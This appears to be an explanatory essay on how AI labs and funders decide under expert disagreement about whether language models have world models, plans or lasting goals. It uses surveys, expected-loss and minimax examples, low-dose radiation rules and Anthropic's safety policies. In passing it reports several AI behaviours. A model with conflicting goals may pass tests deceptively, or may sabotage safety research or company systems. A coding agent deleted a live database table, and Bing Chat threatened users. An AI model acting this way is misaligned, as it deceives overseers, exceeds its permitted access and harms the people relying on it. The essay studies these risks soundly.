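# How AI labs and funders should act while experts disagree about how models work

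## The disputed questions and the decisions that depend on them

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind "agents", which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies know how to build these models, but researchers still disagree about how they work, in particular whether they contain some representation of the world, plan ahead internally, or pursue goals. A system with its own goals calls for different precautions from a system without any. The companies that build the models (the "labs") and the foundations and public agencies that pay for safety research (the "funders") have to choose those precautions while these questions are unsettled.

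Labs and funders have roughly five options. They can act as if the more dangerous answer were true, average the experts' opinions, look for measures that would help no matter who is right, divide their resources among the rival views, or pay for research to settle the question before they commit. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on what the experts disagree about and how bad a wrong decision would be.

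### Outputs and internal activity

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying numerical strength, or "weights". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how such a network produces text. The weights are set by an optimisation procedure rather than by hand. As the network processes training text, the procedure gradually adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". To generate a paragraph, the software appends a likely token, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. To turn this text-completer into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

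Nobody designed the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They can study outputs, for example by giving a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that favours "are" behaves as if it had identified "keys" as the subject, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. But it might be using a shortcut, and outputs alone often cannot rule that out.

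Researchers can also look inside the model, at the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes the sentence. A researcher may be able to tell from these numbers whether the subject is plural. That shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. So the researcher erases the information and checks whether the model now gets the verb wrong. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, it did. Research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations is called interpretability. Behavioural tests judge a model only by its outputs and actions.

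### The three questions

A **world model** is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system uses to produce its outputs. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa gives the example of someone who wants to balance a marble on a beach ball on a stove pot on grass and asks a chatbot in what order to put them down. Models answer correctly, although the question presumably never appeared in their training text. Something inside the model may represent which objects roll and which stay still, or the model may instead have absorbed many loose regularities in how people write about stacking things.

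Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes the two camps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world that the text describes. Others think the models succeed by approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that training on text alone would never bring a system close to human intelligence, even if it continued "until the heat death of the universe". The sceptics' alternative to world models is "bags of heuristics", which *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, in Quanta Magazine, describes as scores of disconnected rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. Vafa leans towards this view, because he thinks the apparent world models often fail on closer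 inspection.

**Internal planning** is computation inside a model that represents a later output and shapes the earlier steps leading to it. A person who says "it's raining, take an..." already has "umbrella" in mind, or the word would have been "a". Does a language model that produces "an" at that point also represent the umbrella in advance? Or has it merely picked up that "an" is common after such words? (A plan that a chatbot writes out on the screen is another matter, since anyone can read it.)

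People who doubt that language models plan ahead tend to argue that a network trained to predict one token, and which produces one token at a time, has no need to represent anything beyond the next token. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy" because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A network might come to represent later words because doing so improves its prediction of the next one. This shows only that planning is possible, and researchers have to examine a model to find out whether it plans.

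**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its pursuing an outcome and adapting when blocked. Someone walking to the station will try another street if the first is closed, whereas someone following a memorised list of turns will stop. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved, and concludes that many AI systems qualify as agents with beliefs and desires. It also notes the usual objection that a model's outputs may not reflect any stable state inside it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that people are wrong to infer a unified subject with stable goals from fluent, first-person chat, and also wrong to treat next-token prediction as proof that a model only shuffles symbols.

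For safety, the important question is whether a model has aims that persist from one task to the next and conflict with what its developers intended. This is narrower than the philosophical question of whether models have goals at all. An agent that works around a broken web page to book a train ticket is goal-directed for ten minutes, but nobody worries about that.

### How the experts divide

The best-known measurement of this disagreement predates the release of ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 327 respondents who had published recently in the field,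 51% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 49% of their colleagues would agree, so they knew that the field was split. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe.

The sample covered about 5% of eligible researchers and leaned heavily American, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The wording matters more, because the survey's designers deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Some of the 51% and some of the 49% may therefore have agreed about what such a model could do.

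Newer surveys address goals more directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People with the tool view also tended to believe that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated.

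Field's explanation is that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Among respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself), 29% took the tool view, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could just as well run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the term. Field also had respondents read a short text, for most of them a warning about the dangers of technology, and their opinions barely changed. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded.

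The largest recent exercise among risk specialists is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. One was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 of the experts claimed expertise. The average estimate was about a 17% chance that this risk would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they took pragmatic precautions. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

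The experts behind those averages disagreed widely, and some rejected the premise. One did not think any AI tools were "so advanced that they can create their own goals yet". Another attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". A third objected to that and cited a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database. The deletion presumably served a subtask of the user's request, and this expert was willing to call that an AI goal in conflict with a human one. A fourth expected models in 2030 to independently complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought misaligned aims could well go undetected for a critical period.

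A much bigger survey appears to show the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 people who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most. Of these, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and still worry most about something else. Saeri and colleagues also concede that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their peers, and O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in mid-2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Still, the surveys establish that neither outlook is fringe, so a lab or funder cannot resolve the problem by following the consensus.

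### Facts, definitions and evidence

Some of this disagreement is about facts. For example, two research groups can test whether erasing a piece of a model's internal activity changes its answers, and compare their results.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Mitchell gives several published definitions of "world model" and then a spectrum from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which uses the solar system as its example. The spectrum starts with a look-up table of stored answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later on. A simulator can also work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell sees evidence in language models for something like maps, possibly for something like orreries, and not much for detailed simulators.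 So two researchers can accept every number in the same experiment and still report opposite conclusions, because one means a map and the other means a simulator. The deleted database table is a similar case, since nobody on the panel disputed what the agent had done.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over what counts as evidence. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), said in 2023 that there was no widely agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands, but that a study of a small network trained on the board game Othello had persuaded him anyway. Sceptics can attribute any correct answer to a shortcut, and enthusiasts can attribute any failure to an incidental obstacle.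 Millière and Buckner point out that both explanations are sometimes right and that the field has no consensus on how to decide between them. More data will not help much unless the two sides agree beforehand what a given result would mean.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) come closest to counting how often each type of disagreement occurs. For *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, matched optimists with pessimists, and classified the points where their reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Each type calls for a different remedy. Research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes, forecasts can improve as evidence comes in, disputes about definitions require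 translation, and disputes about values require negotiation.

That is fairly encouraging, but it probably makes the disputes over how models work look better than they are. The guests mostly argued about where AI is heading, and much less about what goes on inside a network. About 40% of the definitions in their arguments were unstated, so the software had to infer them. The scheme also has no category for disagreement over what counts as evidence.

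### What labs and funders have to decide

A lab's most basic decision is how far to trust behavioural tests. If a model has no lasting goals, good behaviour across many tests is decent evidence that it will behave well in use, at least in situations resembling the tests. How far that evidence carries over to unfamiliar situations depends partly on whether the model has a world model or a bag of heuristics. If a model has lasting goals that conflict with the developers', it may behave well in tests because doing so serves those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. It also describes the present evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal.

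Labs also decide how much access to give agents, such as whether an agent may only read files or may also run code, send email and alter a live database. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses its model Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other agent work inside the company. Its risk assessment covers the possibility that a model exploits such access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. One of the reasons Anthropic gives for considering this risk acceptable is that it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals", which is a contested scientific judgement.

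Labs also have to decide when to release a model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The new estimate may not have led to that decision, but a lab has to weigh the two together.

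Funders have to divide limited money among research programmes, and experts give them conflicting advice. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public and to stop speculating about distant ones. Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, and compares it to the scepticism that delayed action on climate change. A funder who agrees with O'Donovan and colleagues might pay for work on fraud, misinformation and reliability, while one who agrees with Field might pay for interpretability research or for ways of containing a model that nobody can trust.

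### A worked example

Decision analysts speak of **deep uncertainty** when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from decades of claims. No such record exists for misaligned AI, and Saeri and colleagues give the missing base rates as one reason estimates are so hard to calibrate.

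A small example shows how this affects a decision. A lab has a new model and three options. Under "tests only", it releases the model based on behavioural tests alone. Under "layered safeguards", it releases the model with restricted permissions, monitoring and human approval for risky actions. These safeguards involve some loss in any event and would prevent much of the harm, but not all of it. Under "hold back", the lab does not release the model and gives up the benefits, whatever the truth about the model. The table gives the loss in each case, using invented numbers and arbitrary units.

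| Option | Loss if the model lacks lasting goals | Loss if it has dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0 | 100 |
| Layered safeguards | 10 | 40 |
| Hold back | 25 | 25 |

Two camps, also invented, disagree about the chance of dangerous lasting goals. The sceptics put it at 1% and the worried experts at 60%. Each camp can calculate an option's **expected loss**, which is the sum of the loss in each possible case multiplied by that case's probability. For the sceptics, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1 for "tests only", 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 40 = 10.3 for "layered safeguards", and 25 for "hold back", so they choose "tests only" by a wide margin.

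The worried experts do the same calculation with their own probability. Their expected loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60 for "tests only", 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 for "layered safeguards", and again 25 for "hold back". They therefore choose "hold back" by a narrow margin.

Both camps calculate correctly, and they agree on every loss in the table. Their agreement on losses is a simplification, but a fairly realistic one, since Koçak and colleagues found that values accounted for only about a tenth of the root disagreements on existential risk. In the example, the camps disagree only because one uses 1% and the other uses 60%, and a lab that belongs to neither camp does not know which figure to use.

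Another measure, **regret**, can be calculated without probabilities. It is how much more an option loses in a given case than the best option for that case. If the model lacks lasting goals, the best option is "tests only", with a loss of 0, so "hold back" has a regret of 25 and "layered safeguards" a regret of 10. If the model has dangerous goals, the best option is "hold back", with a loss of 25, so "tests only" has a regret of 75 and "layered safeguards" a regret of 15.

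## Acting as if the dangerous answer were true

A lab that cannot choose between the two camps' figures could prepare for the more damaging case. This applies the **precautionary principle**, which holds that a serious possible harm can justify protective measures before anyone has shown that the harm is real. A lab that follows this principle treats a new model as if it had dangerous lasting goals until good evidence shows that it has none.

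### The case for precaution

The simplest argument is that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Holding back a harmless model loses the lab revenue and temporarily leaves its customers without a useful product, whereas releasing a dangerous model might contribute to a catastrophe. In the table, wrongly holding back is a loss of 25 and wrongly relying on tests is a loss of 100. Someone who cannot tell which mistake they are about to make has a reason to risk the less harmful one.

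Some mistakes are also permanent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that by the time people understand well what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI to a pandemic. Closing a border works best when there are few cases, which is also when officials know least about the disease. A year later they know more, but closing the border achieves little, so the case for strong action can weaken even as the evidence improves.

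Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), treats tampering by a model inside an AI company as a danger of this kind. The model could influence the training of its successor, and nobody could reverse sabotage that went unnoticed.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is not a fair sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. The paper is replying to the common view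 that labs and governments should wait for evidence before they accept large costs. In 2024, for example, several members of Congress opposed a California AI bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". One weakness of the comparison is that people remember the warnings that came true. The tobacco case shows that an industry can exploit honest uncertainty, but it is not evidence that any particular AI risk is real.

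If the evidence is incomplete partly because labs control it, it makes sense to put the burden on them to show that their models are safe, rather than on critics to show that the models are dangerous. Labs have the models, the staff to examine them and the profits from releasing them, while other people would bear much of any harm.

The usual way to meet such a burden is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case may no longer prove that anyone understands the system. Companies are under pressure to move quickly, and AI now helps to produce documents that can look coherent without any human understanding behind them. Barrett and colleagues also hold that a decision *not* to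 deploy a model requires sufficient understanding. A strict believer in precaution would disagree, because they think ignorance is enough reason to hold back.

Casper and colleagues do not go that far either. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers all produce the missing evidence, and the main burden is paperwork. Their argument gives a lab good reason to document and disclose its risks now, but it doesn't establish that the lab should hold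 the model back.

### The worst-case rule

The strictest form of precaution is a rule that decision theorists call minimax. A decision-maker who follows it chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. In the example, the largest loss is 100 for "tests only", 40 for "layered safeguards" and 25 for "hold back", so the choice is "hold back".

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities. Sceptics and worried experts who follow it reach the same answer, and would do so even if they all agreed that the chance of dangerous goals was one in a million. This makes the rule useful to a lab that has no credible probabilities. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of AI forecasts, who wrote that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason not to act on speculative estimates, but someone who follows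 the worst-case rule can accept that the data are missing and still hold the model back.

If the sceptics are right, a lab that chooses "hold back" accepts a loss of 25 to avoid an expected loss of 1. "Hold back" has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of dangerous goals is above 50%. (If that chance is *p*, "layered safeguards" has an expected loss of 10 + 30*p*, which reaches 25 when *p* is one half.) A lab that uses the worst-case rule here therefore acts as if dangerous goals were more likely than not, even if nobody at the lab believes that.

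The rule is also sensitive to a few entries in the table. If better monitoring cut the loss from a dangerous model under "layered safeguards" from 40 to 20, the rule would select "layered safeguards". So a lab that takes the worst case seriously has a strong reason to improve its safeguards, and it need not oppose every release. (A related rule, which minimises the largest regret instead of the largest loss, selects "layered safeguards" even with the original numbers.)

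### Low-dose radiation

Radiation regulators have followed a milder form of precaution for about fifty years. Ionising radiation, which X-ray machines and nuclear reactors produce, damages DNA, and at high doses it causes cancer, but scientists still dispute the risk at low doses. Regulators have long relied on the **linear no-threshold model** (LNT). According to the American Institute of Physics, this model assumes that the extra cancer risk is directly proportional to the dose and that no dose is completely safe.

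If every exposure to radiation does some harm, reducing even a small dose helps. US rules therefore set maximum doses and also require plants, hospitals and universities to keep even exposures below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard known as ALARA.

Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, quoted by AIP, says the current standards rest on evidence from people who received very high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. Regulators also needed a figure for much lower doses, and the linear model gets one in the simplest way, by drawing a straight line from the high-dose data down to zero. The line is also a cautious choice. It overstates the risk and wastes some money if the body can repair small amounts of damage and doses below some threshold are safe. But if regulators assumed a safe threshold and were wrong, people would develop cancers that nobody could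 trace to the radiation.

More studies have not settled the matter, mostly because of the number of people they would need. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) notes that below a few hundred millirems (a unit of radiation dose), it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. For example, if 20% of people die of cancer anyway and a large dose raises this to 25%, a study needs about a thousand exposed and a thousand unexposed people to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

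If the linear model is right, a hundredth of that dose raises the death rate from 20% to 20.05%. The number of people a study needs grows with the square of the reduction in the effect, so detecting an effect a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many people, or about ten million in each group. The groups would also have to match almost perfectly, because a slight difference in smoking rates could easily account for 0.05 percentage points. A study of realistic size will probably find no clear effect whether or not there is a threshold, so finding no effect is only weak evidence against either side.

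The same arithmetic makes it hard to say what the default has achieved. It kept doses below the legal limits, which prevented some cancers if the linear model is right, but nobody can identify the people who avoided them. The drawbacks are easier to see. When the US Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, it cited "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

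The department was acting on a May 2025 order from President Trump that called the linear model flawed and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator, to reconsider both the model and ALARA. At a public NRC meeting that July, some presenters said the model was inappropriate for low doses and others said recent science still supported it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the most significant revision of NRC radiation standards since 1991.

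The NRC's proposal would keep the linear model and the dose limits but remove ALARA. The NRC argues that the model may lead to overly conservative protection at low doses, and it wants a "less-subjective, graded approach", in which the required measures get stricter as doses near the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks that companies designing small ones could move faster. The NRC also said that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but studies at low doses would probably miss a small effect.

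The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the agency of bending to political pressure, and points out that the NRC confirmed the basic science behind the linear model while proposing to relax the protections. The NRC had not yet made the plan final at the end of August, when Brumfiel (2026) covered it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

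Regulators acted for decades without an answer to the scientific question, which is one point in favor of precaution. But they never applied the worst-case rule, which, taken literally, could have meant closing every reactor and X-ray department whose radiation might kill someone. The word "reasonably" in ALARA let operators consider cost. The history also suggests that precaution is politically fragile. In 2025 the government turned against the linear model, although no discovery had overturned it. The government wanted more nuclear power, and the standard's costs were more visible than its benefits. Safeguards on AI models have the same problem, since customers notice when a filter blocks a legitimate request but can't see the catastrophes it prevents.

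### Anthropic's stricter protections

Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was such a model. It clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter protections, so it switched them on.

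Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, describes this as a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic did rule out the need for stronger protections on a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the ordinary ones. For Opus 4, AI models called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

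Here a developer did put the burden of proof on itself, but the concern was misuse by people, not goals inside the model. Anthropic still released the model, a choice that corresponds to "layered safeguards" in the table. The choice was easier because Anthropic could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost, as it said in a post about a later rewrite of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It added that this might not remain true of the protections that more capable models would need.

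Anthropic has taken a smaller precautionary step on misaligned goals. Its earlier policy required a written case about the risks from such goals once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It had therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model passed the threshold. These reports are a process measure in Casper and colleagues' sense. They take staff time but don't delay a useful product for long.

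The 2026 post also describes how hard it is to resolve such uncertainty. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company found that its uncertainty was enough to justify its own safeguards but was weak grounds for asking other companies and governments to act.

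In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic is more hesitant to commit to precautions. It still promises to maintain or improve the Level 3 protections. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, it recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for now, but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

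Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

### When delay is also dangerous

Anthropic's reason for this change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is an example of a general objection to the precautionary principle, that people can invoke it against every option, including delay. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, people must reject both releasing a model and delaying it, since a delay might let a careless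 rival take the lead.

The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on which dangers someone has thought to include in the table. Suppose a rival will release a similar model with weaker protections if the lab holds back, which raises the loss from holding back a dangerous model from 25 to 45. The largest loss is now 45 for "hold back" and 40 for "layered safeguards", so the rule selects "layered safeguards". Anthropic may be right about its rivals, but it also profits from releasing models, and Casper and colleagues' warning about interested parties applies to arguments against delay as much as to demands for evidence.

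Kapoor and Narayanan discuss government restrictions meant to prevent AI misuse in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they think a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm, particularly when it falls on people who did not cause the harm. As an example, they note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and later lifted the restrictions. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible, and few people would have known what they were missing if the restrictions had lasted.

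The usual reply is to limit the precautionary principle to irreversible harms. A lab can still release a delayed model next month, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Delay and release are then no longer symmetrical, and the principle favours whichever option leaves more choices open. This seems to me the right reading, or at least the most defensible one.

It also makes the principle much narrower. A company that serves a chatbot from its own computers can withdraw it, so it has less reason for precaution than a company that publishes the weights or lets a model work unsupervised on its successor.

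Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient can die waiting for a drug that a model would have helped to discover, and a lab that falls behind its rivals may never catch up. The reply also needs some limit on which irreversible harms count, because people can imagine almost any decision leading to a permanent disaster. To set aside the far-fetched ones, a lab needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

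## Averaging the experts' probabilities

A lab or funder can get a rough probability from the people who study the question. If it cannot tell whether the sceptics' 1% or the worried experts' 60% is right, it could give some credence to each, combine the two figures into one, and choose the option with the lowest expected loss at that figure. But the method it uses to combine them can change which option that is.

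### Toby Ord's broad timelines

Experts also disagree about when AI will start to transform the world. Some expect this within a few years and others in several decades. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should stop trying to decide which expert is right. He thinks people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability over many possible dates.

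Anyone who is sure of a narrow range of dates has to believe that well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Ord points out that between equals, the other person sees it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

Many of the experts are unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's 80% range, for a somewhat different milestone, runs from 3 to 100 years.

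Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible answer is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen until it is too late for a considered response. He prefers to calculate with the whole probability distribution. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes about a fifth of the book's expected value, which may still leave it worth writing.

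The dispute over AI risk has lasted too, and months of structured debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute brought the camps little closer. But Ord's argument only partly applies here. Experts' forecasts of a date can fall anywhere in a range and overlap a good deal, while whether a particular model has dangerous lasting goals is closer to a yes-or-no question. Spreading belief across the two camps gives a probability somewhere between 1% and 60%, and the lab still has to decide how much weight to give each camp.

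### Why the other side deserves some weight

Philosophers call this problem **peer disagreement**. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses "epistemic peer" to mean someone you would expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. Elga defends the "equal weight view", which holds that when you find that a peer disagrees with you, you should think they are as likely to be right as you are.

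He asks the reader to imagine two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose each were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough races, each could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. That is absurd, because neither has learned anything about who was right.

Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, gives a more everyday example. Two friends regularly split a restaurant bill in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. The first cannot simply reply that the answer is $43, so the friend must have made a mistake. Christensen's principle of "Independence" rules out this reply, because it requires people to judge the other person's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning.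 By the same principle, a sceptical research director cannot dismiss the worried experts by arguing that language models are only bags of heuristics.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference between two people's probabilities ignores the evidence they started with. Suppose that evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it as 70% and the other as 90%. If they split the difference, both will believe 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly thinks people should weigh the original evidence together with the opinions. Christensen accepts that a compromise cannot cancel earlier mistakes, but thinks it can still be the right response to the disagreement itself.

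Kelly also concedes that if all you know about a question is how your peers' opinions divide, you should give each opinion equal weight. A foundation officer who cannot assess an interpretability paper is in roughly that position. A lab whose own staff have examined the model has more evidence and should take their findings into account. Averaging is therefore easier to justify for many funders than for the labs.

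Philosophers have not settled the general question. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that some of them reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it should become less confident in it. Christensen replies that almost any sensible rule about listening to other people could undermine itself in this way. A later defence, *More hope for conciliationism*, argues that the compromising view probably follows if evidence of our own fallibility should change our beliefs at all, but grants that whether it should is still an open question.

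### Two ways to combine the figures

The simplest formula is the **weighted average of probabilities**. If the camps' probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the lab gives the second camp a weight of *w*, then

pooled probability = (1 − *w*) × *p*₁ + *w* × *p*₂.

With equal weights this is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.305, or 30.5%.

The other common formula is the **geometric mean of odds**. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 1% becomes 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and 60% becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With two camps, the lab multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

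pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂) = √(0.0101 × 1.5) ≈ 0.123.

To turn odds back into a probability, the lab divides them by one plus themselves. Here 0.123/1.123 is about 11%.

| Option | Expected loss at 30.5% | Expected loss at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 30.5 | about 11 |
| Layered safeguards | 19.15 | about 13.3 |
| Hold back | 25 | 25 |

"Tests only" has the lowest expected loss when the probability is below about 14%, and "layered safeguards" has the lowest between 14% and 50%. The weighted average falls in the higher range and the geometric mean in the lower, so a lab would choose "layered safeguards" using the first and "tests only" using the second. Two labs could therefore consult the same experts, trust them equally and agree on every loss, yet act differently because they used different formulas.

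One advantage of the geometric mean is that it responds to very low probabilities, which can reflect strong evidence. If the sceptics lowered their figure from 1% to 0.01%, the weighted average would fall only from 30.5% to 30%, while the geometric mean would fall from 11% to about 1.2%. The geometric mean was also slightly more accurate than the plain average on several hundred resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

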